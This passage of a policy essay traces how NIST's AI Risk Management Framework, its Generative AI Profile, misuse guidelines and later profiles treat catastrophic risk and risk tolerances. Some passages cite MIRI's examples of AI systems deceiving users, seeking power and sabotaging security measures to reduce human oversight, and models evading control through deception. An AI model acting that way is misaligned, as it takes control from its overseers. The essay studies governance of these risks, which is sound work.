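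Whether the advice to stop overrides Birch's choice depends on what it means for a catastrophic risk to be "present". Read literally, such a risk is present whenever the chance of catastrophe is above zero. Both developers would then have to stop, and so would anyone else who could not rule out a catastrophe. NIST can hardly have intended this, since it warns in the same passage that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive.

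The more natural reading is that catastrophic risks count when they reach an unacceptable level. But Birch has already decided that 1 in 100,000 is acceptable. NIST doesn't specify what probability or number of deaths would make a risk unacceptable, and it names nobody outside the company to decide. In the sentence before its advice to stop, NIST lets the organisation determine which of its risks are highest. In practice, Birch's executives decide whether a catastrophic risk is present.

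The word "reasonable" constrains them a little. A court or an insurer that used the framework as a guide to due care might ask whether a reasonable company would have chosen Birch's limit, though a court would probably ask only after a disaster.

Birch's limit also applies only to Birch. If 20 developers each ran the same independent risk, the yearly chance of at least one disaster would be about 1 in 5,000, twice what Birch considers tolerable, even though each developer would be well within the limit.

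### The Future of Life Institute's reaction

Version 1.0 did not include the class of unacceptable risks or the rule against netting that the Future of Life Institute had sought, but the institute welcomed it. The institute's *Statement Regarding the Release of NIST's AI RMF* (2023) called the framework "a global public good" and praised NIST's commitment to keep updating it. It did not mention catastrophic risk. The institute now looked to organisations' leaders to set "clear boundaries around acceptable outcomes", and noted that many firms had already limited their work on weapons.

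The institute doubted that goodwill would be enough to make companies use the framework, and proposed four incentives. Prestigious AI conferences could require people who submit papers to comply with it. Insurers could offer better coverage to organisations that evaluate their risks with the framework or something similar. Governments could favour suppliers that can show they comply. Organisations that publicly committed resources to the process could also gain goodwill from consumers.

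Insurance and government contracts are probably the most powerful of these, because they involve money. But compliance is hard to demonstrate when a framework's users choose which parts to apply and set their own limits. Alder and Birch could each show an insurer that they had documented a tolerance and assessed a system against it. The Future of Life Institute wanted incentives to reward organisations that effectively reduce risk, which would require the insurer to judge whether the tolerance is acceptable.

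## What later profiles and guidelines did with catastrophic risk

Version 1.0 left each organisation to decide how much catastrophic risk to accept. NIST could be more specific in a profile, because a profile doesn't have to suit every organisation. Its later documents named particular dangers, mainly weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, and gave developers fairly detailed advice on how to look for them, but still set no limit on how much risk to accept.

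### The Generative AI Profile

In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told NIST to supplement the framework with a companion on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. NIST published a draft in April 2024 and the final *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* that July.

Groups worried about catastrophic risk were better represented this time. About ten of the roughly eighty entries in NIST's list of comments on the draft come from groups that work on the dangers of advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute, GovAI and Berkeley all commented again. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had not commented in 2022 despite the appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, sent seven pages.

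The draft and the final profile list the same twelve risks, though NIST renamed a few between April and July. Most are familiar problems, such as leaks of personal data, copyright infringement, bias, and chatbots confidently making false statements. Two could plausibly lead to a catastrophe: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and help with cyberattacks.

In April NIST called the weapons category "CBRN Information". The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024), which studies pandemics and biological weapons, objected that this was too broad, because it would cover general facts about the anthrax bacterium, and too narrow, because it would leave out an automated laboratory that could make a pathogen without giving its user any information. NIST changed the name to "CBRN Information or Capabilities" and widened the definition to include help with design.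 It did not follow the center's advice to treat the four kinds of weapon separately, although developers would probably need different safeguards for each.

NIST wrote that in recent studies language models had given people planning a biological attack minimal help beyond what a search engine offers, and that an attacker would still need expertise, materials and equipment. The Johns Hopkins center was less reassured by the research. In a study by OpenAI, experts with access to GPT-4 scored higher on all five measures of bioweapons planning, though not by a statistically significant margin. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected in *NIST Seeks Comments on Draft AI Guidance Documents* that a RAND study NIST relied on applied only to models that people reach through a company's interface. Someone with their own copy of a model can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

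NIST's final wording was, if anything, milder. In April it wrote that these capabilities "should be carefully monitored", but in July it wrote only that monitoring them would enhance assessments of the risk. The studies are also a poor guide to the models of late 2026, which are several generations newer.

The profile has a little over 200 suggested actions, each attached to one of the framework's subcategories. For CBRN risks, NIST advises developers to write a test plan and a response policy before they begin developing a highly capable model. It also suggests that they take reasonable steps to find CBRN information in their training data and remove it where appropriate. If a system may threaten national security, NIST advises them to have professionals from that field help assess it. The advice to plan early is probably the most valuable, since a company that has already paid to develop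 a model has a strong reason to find its test results acceptable.

### What GovAI's researchers obtained

*Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI*, by six GovAI researchers (Murray, Schuett and colleagues, 2024), proposed adding six risks to the list: job losses from automation, persuasion and deception, accidents, collective failure, loss of control, and election interference. NIST made none of them a category. Its final text covers collective failure best, by describing "algorithmic monocultures", in which many organisations rely on the same algorithm and may therefore fail together. This is essentially the correlation risk that the Future of Life Institute had listed in 2022, although NIST's examples are hiring and lending rather than hospitals or power stations.

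The researchers had more success with practical measures:

| Request | NIST's final profile |
|---|---|
| Levels of capability at which a developer would pause | Minimum thresholds for approving deployment, which each organisation sets for itself |
| A safety policy for catastrophic risks, with a commitment to pause if safeguards are inadequate | No such policy, but a plan to halt systems that pose unacceptable risk |
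| Staged release, in which a developer gives access to a model gradually | Included, as something to consider |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Included, with conditions |
| A risk committee on the board and a chief risk officer | Not included |
| Numerical or partly numerical estimates of likelihood and impact | Not included as a general requirement |

NIST wants organisations to protect whistleblowers who report a breach of the law or a risk to public safety that is "specific and empirically well-substantiated". An engineer might have good reasons to fear a disaster that has never happened and still be unable to meet that standard.

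NIST also returned to the question of when to stop. Its April draft, as Murray and colleagues quoted it, advised organisations to reconsider their risk tolerances in light of several broad risks. In July, NIST added unacceptable risks to this advice and took its examples from version 1.0, with one change. Version 1.0 referred to situations where "catastrophic risks are present", while the profile refers to those where "large-scale risks could occur". The new phrase avoids the question of what it means for a risk to be present. But a large-scale risk could occur with almost any widely used system, so an organisation still has to decide which ones are unacceptable.

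Version 1.0 listed accepting a risk among the general responses to it. For risks that exceed an organisation's tolerance, NIST now lists mitigating, transferring and avoiding them, but not accepting them, which is a small improvement. This would not restrain Birch, the hypothetical developer, because its risk is within its own generous limit.

### Misalignment leaves the list

In *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024), MIRI mainly asked for a separate category for misalignment, defined as the risk that a system's objectives, actions or behaviour do not match what people value, intend or expect. Its examples included systems that deceive users, seek power or sabotage security measures to reduce human oversight.

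The April draft mentioned misaligned goals under "Human-AI Configuration", a category about how people and AI systems interact. MIRI thought this was the wrong place, since a system can pursue the wrong goal without anyone interacting with it. It suggested keeping that category for problems like over-reliance and emotional attachment. NIST removed misalignment from the category but did not add it elsewhere on the list, leaving only a passing reference in an appendix to misalignment "between systems and users".

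The likely reason is NIST's general rule, stated in the final profile, that the profile covered risks for which there was already empirical evidence and did not consider "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. MIRI had conceded that current systems lacked many of the capabilities that would make misalignment seriously dangerous, which weakened its case under this rule.

But NIST did not apply the rule evenly. Its discussion of CBRN weapons begins with "In the future" and then reports evidence that the danger was still small. There was also some evidence of mild misalignment in the research MIRI cited on sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells users what they seem to want to hear.

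MIRI had much more success with its suggested actions. At least four of them appear in the final profile in nearly the same words. One is to set up warning systems that detect when people are using a model in a new domain, where earlier assumptions about its safety may no longer hold. Another is to re-examine why an organisation originally judged a system safe to deploy. The wording is so close that coincidence is unlikely, as with the Future of Life Institute's sentence in the concept paper.

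NIST's edits sometimes dropped the concern behind a suggestion, however. MIRI had noted that there may be strong economic or social incentives not to switch a system off, and asked for protocols to ensure that people still could. NIST included the protocols but not the incentives. MIRI had also suggested testing a system "for its ability to circumvent security and safety measures". A similar NIST action, which may derive from this suggestion, covers a system's vulnerability to having its safety measures circumvented. MIRI was worried that the system would get around its safeguards, whereas NIST's version most naturally describes a person doing so.

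NIST did not adopt MIRI's most demanding proposal, which would have required the developer of any system that could cause large-scale harm to make an affirmative case that continued development or deployment was safe. Under version 1.0, an organisation stops when it finds that a risk is unacceptable. MIRI's rule would also have required it to stop when it did not know enough to show that the system was safe. In 2022, ITI had argued for almost the opposite of MIRI's position.

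### Guidelines on deliberate misuse

While NIST was finishing the profile, its new U.S. AI Safety Institute was writing separate guidelines on the misuse of dual-use foundation models. These are large general-purpose models that can do useful work but could also seriously threaten security or public health. The institute published a first draft in July 2024 and a revision, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the following January. It recommends using the guidelines together with the AI RMF, though they are not a profile of it.

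The revised draft has seven objectives for developers: identifying how people might misuse a model, planning for that misuse, protecting the model from theft, measuring the risk of misuse, reducing that risk before deployment, watching for misuse afterwards, and disclosing how they did this.

Before training a model, the developer looks at similar existing models and forecasts what the new one will be able to do. It then writes threat profiles that describe who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, how the model could help with each task, and the harm that would result. In a hypothetical attack on a city's water supply, for instance, criminals might have to find a weakness in the utility's network, write code to exploit it, get in unnoticed and then work out how to disrupt the pumps. A model might help a great deal with writing the code but very little with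 disrupting the pumps. The developer estimates the likelihood and impact of each scenario, and later tests its estimates.

This approach suits unprecedented disasters better than version 1.0's advice to judge likelihood from past uses and incident reports. A developer can break an attack on a water supply into steps and test some of them, even if nobody has ever used AI in such an attack. The institute also advises that red teams know at least as much about a model as an attacker would, and that developers make the red team's task easier if it has less time or money than a real attacker. Otherwise, a dangerous model could look safe because the testers were weak.

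The guidelines cover only deliberate misuse and explicitly exclude accidents. This is a little odd because the institute's definition of a dual-use model, taken from the executive order, includes models that could evade human control through deception, which is a danger even if nobody misuses them.

The institute also limits the assessment to marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what attackers could do with existing tools, including other models. This is reasonable for a single developer, who should not have to answer for what people can find with a search engine. But if ten models came out one after another, and each raised the yearly chance of a successful attack by 10% over the tools already available, together they would multiply the chance by about 2.6, even though each developer could call its own contribution small. Developers who assess only their own models will not measure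 this combined increase, so someone else has to.

The institute leaves the acceptable level of misuse risk to "organizational risk tolerances, which may reflect legal and regulatory obligations". It adds that a developer may need to revise its safeguards when its tolerance changes, for example because expected benefits have increased. The Future of Life Institute had asked NIST in 2022 to rule out offsetting risks with benefits in this way. A developer could follow the draft guidelines and accept a higher chance of a biological attack because its product had become more profitable, though a careful developer would presumably count benefits to society as well as revenue.

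The institute's clearest instruction to stop development concerns model theft. If a model is safe only as long as outsiders cannot copy it, the institute advises building it only once the risk of theft is under control. If that risk rises, the developer should adjust or halt further work until it has dealt with the problem. The guidance sets no numerical threshold, but its trigger is much more specific than in version 1.0, and a security team could act on it.

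The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) recommended that the guidelines cover networks of AI agents, through which misuse could spread from one system to the next. The seven objectives do not address such networks separately. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and researchers that promotes open AI, reported that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations in the revised draft.

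NIST released that draft on 15 January 2025 and took comments until 15 March. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order five days after the release. NIST had also cited other legal grounds, so the revocation did not have to end the project, but NIST does not appear to have published a final version.

### Berkeley's own profile

The Berkeley researchers proposed a profile for general-purpose AI in their 2022 paper and published one themselves in 2023. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, announced version 1.1, the profile's first annual update, in *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*. Version 1.1 has eight authors, including Barrett, Newman, Nonnecke and Hendrycks, who had all signed letters to NIST about the framework.

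In the update, the Berkeley group focused more on the companies that build the underlying models and less on those that turn the models into products. It expanded the guidance on red-teaming and on protecting model weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of a model. After years of trying to get its own ideas into NIST's documents, the group also added actions from NIST's Generative AI Profile.

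In Tech Policy Press' *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, the group also called for what NIST had declined to provide: standards with "unacceptable-risk criteria", a legal duty on developers to follow them, and regulators with enough authority and money to enforce them. The Berkeley researchers have since worked on thresholds for intolerable risk.

A hypothetical threshold, not taken from NIST or Berkeley, shows how a criterion of this kind would differ from a risk tolerance. A developer might commit not to release a model if, in a controlled trial, untrained people using it completed a specified dangerous laboratory task at least 10 percentage points more often than people using only a search engine. An outsider could check whether the developer had kept this commitment. If someone else had set the number, the developer could not avoid the restriction by choosing a more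 generous limit.

Such a rule is hard to apply. The AI Safety Institute acknowledged that a realistic trial may be too dangerous to run, in which case testers would have to use a harmless substitute. The trial may also have to be large. If 10% of people succeed with a search engine and 20% with the model, a trial needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A developer that tested only 20 people in each group would usually find no significant difference and could mistake this for evidence of safety. Anyone setting a threshold would therefore also have to specify how to test for it.

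### The framework in 2026

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told NIST to revise the AI RMF by removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of these changes concerned catastrophic risk, so NIST could make them all without altering the framework's advice on when to stop AI development and deployment. The revision was apparently not ready by April 2026, since a paper NIST published that month still links to version 1.0.

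NIST has meanwhile drafted a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its separate cybersecurity framework to AI. Some of the draft's advice would help with a system that is out of control. According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, organisations would decide in advance when to disable an AI system's autonomy and prepare procedures for containing AI during an incident. These measures are meant to protect the organisation's own security, not to limit the danger it may create for others.

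*Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, April 2026) is closer to the original concerns about society-wide harm. It announced that NIST would develop an AI RMF profile for critical infrastructure, the systems a society depends on, such as power and water. The profile would help operators choose ways to manage risk and tell suppliers what they need from an AI system. The intended uses include AI agents that respond to cyberattacks, robots and vehicles with backup safety systems, and software that keeps industrial plants stable.

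The note does not use the words "catastrophic" or "cascading", but Sheh and Stanley plan to cover two relevant properties. Fail-safe operation means a system goes into a safe state when something breaks. Graceful degradation means it loses performance gradually instead of collapsing, preferably while alerting a human supervisor.

Both are useful, but they mainly protect one installation at a time. When a power station's software detects a fault, shutting down is usually safe for that station. But if 100 stations run the same software and shut down in the same minute, the region has a blackout even though each station failed safely. Berkeley had warned NIST about such correlated failures in 2021. The profile could address them by asking operators to find out which models they share and to test what happens when all of them fail together. NIST has not yet settled the profile's contents, and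 it has invited operators, researchers and the public to point out gaps in the existing guidance.
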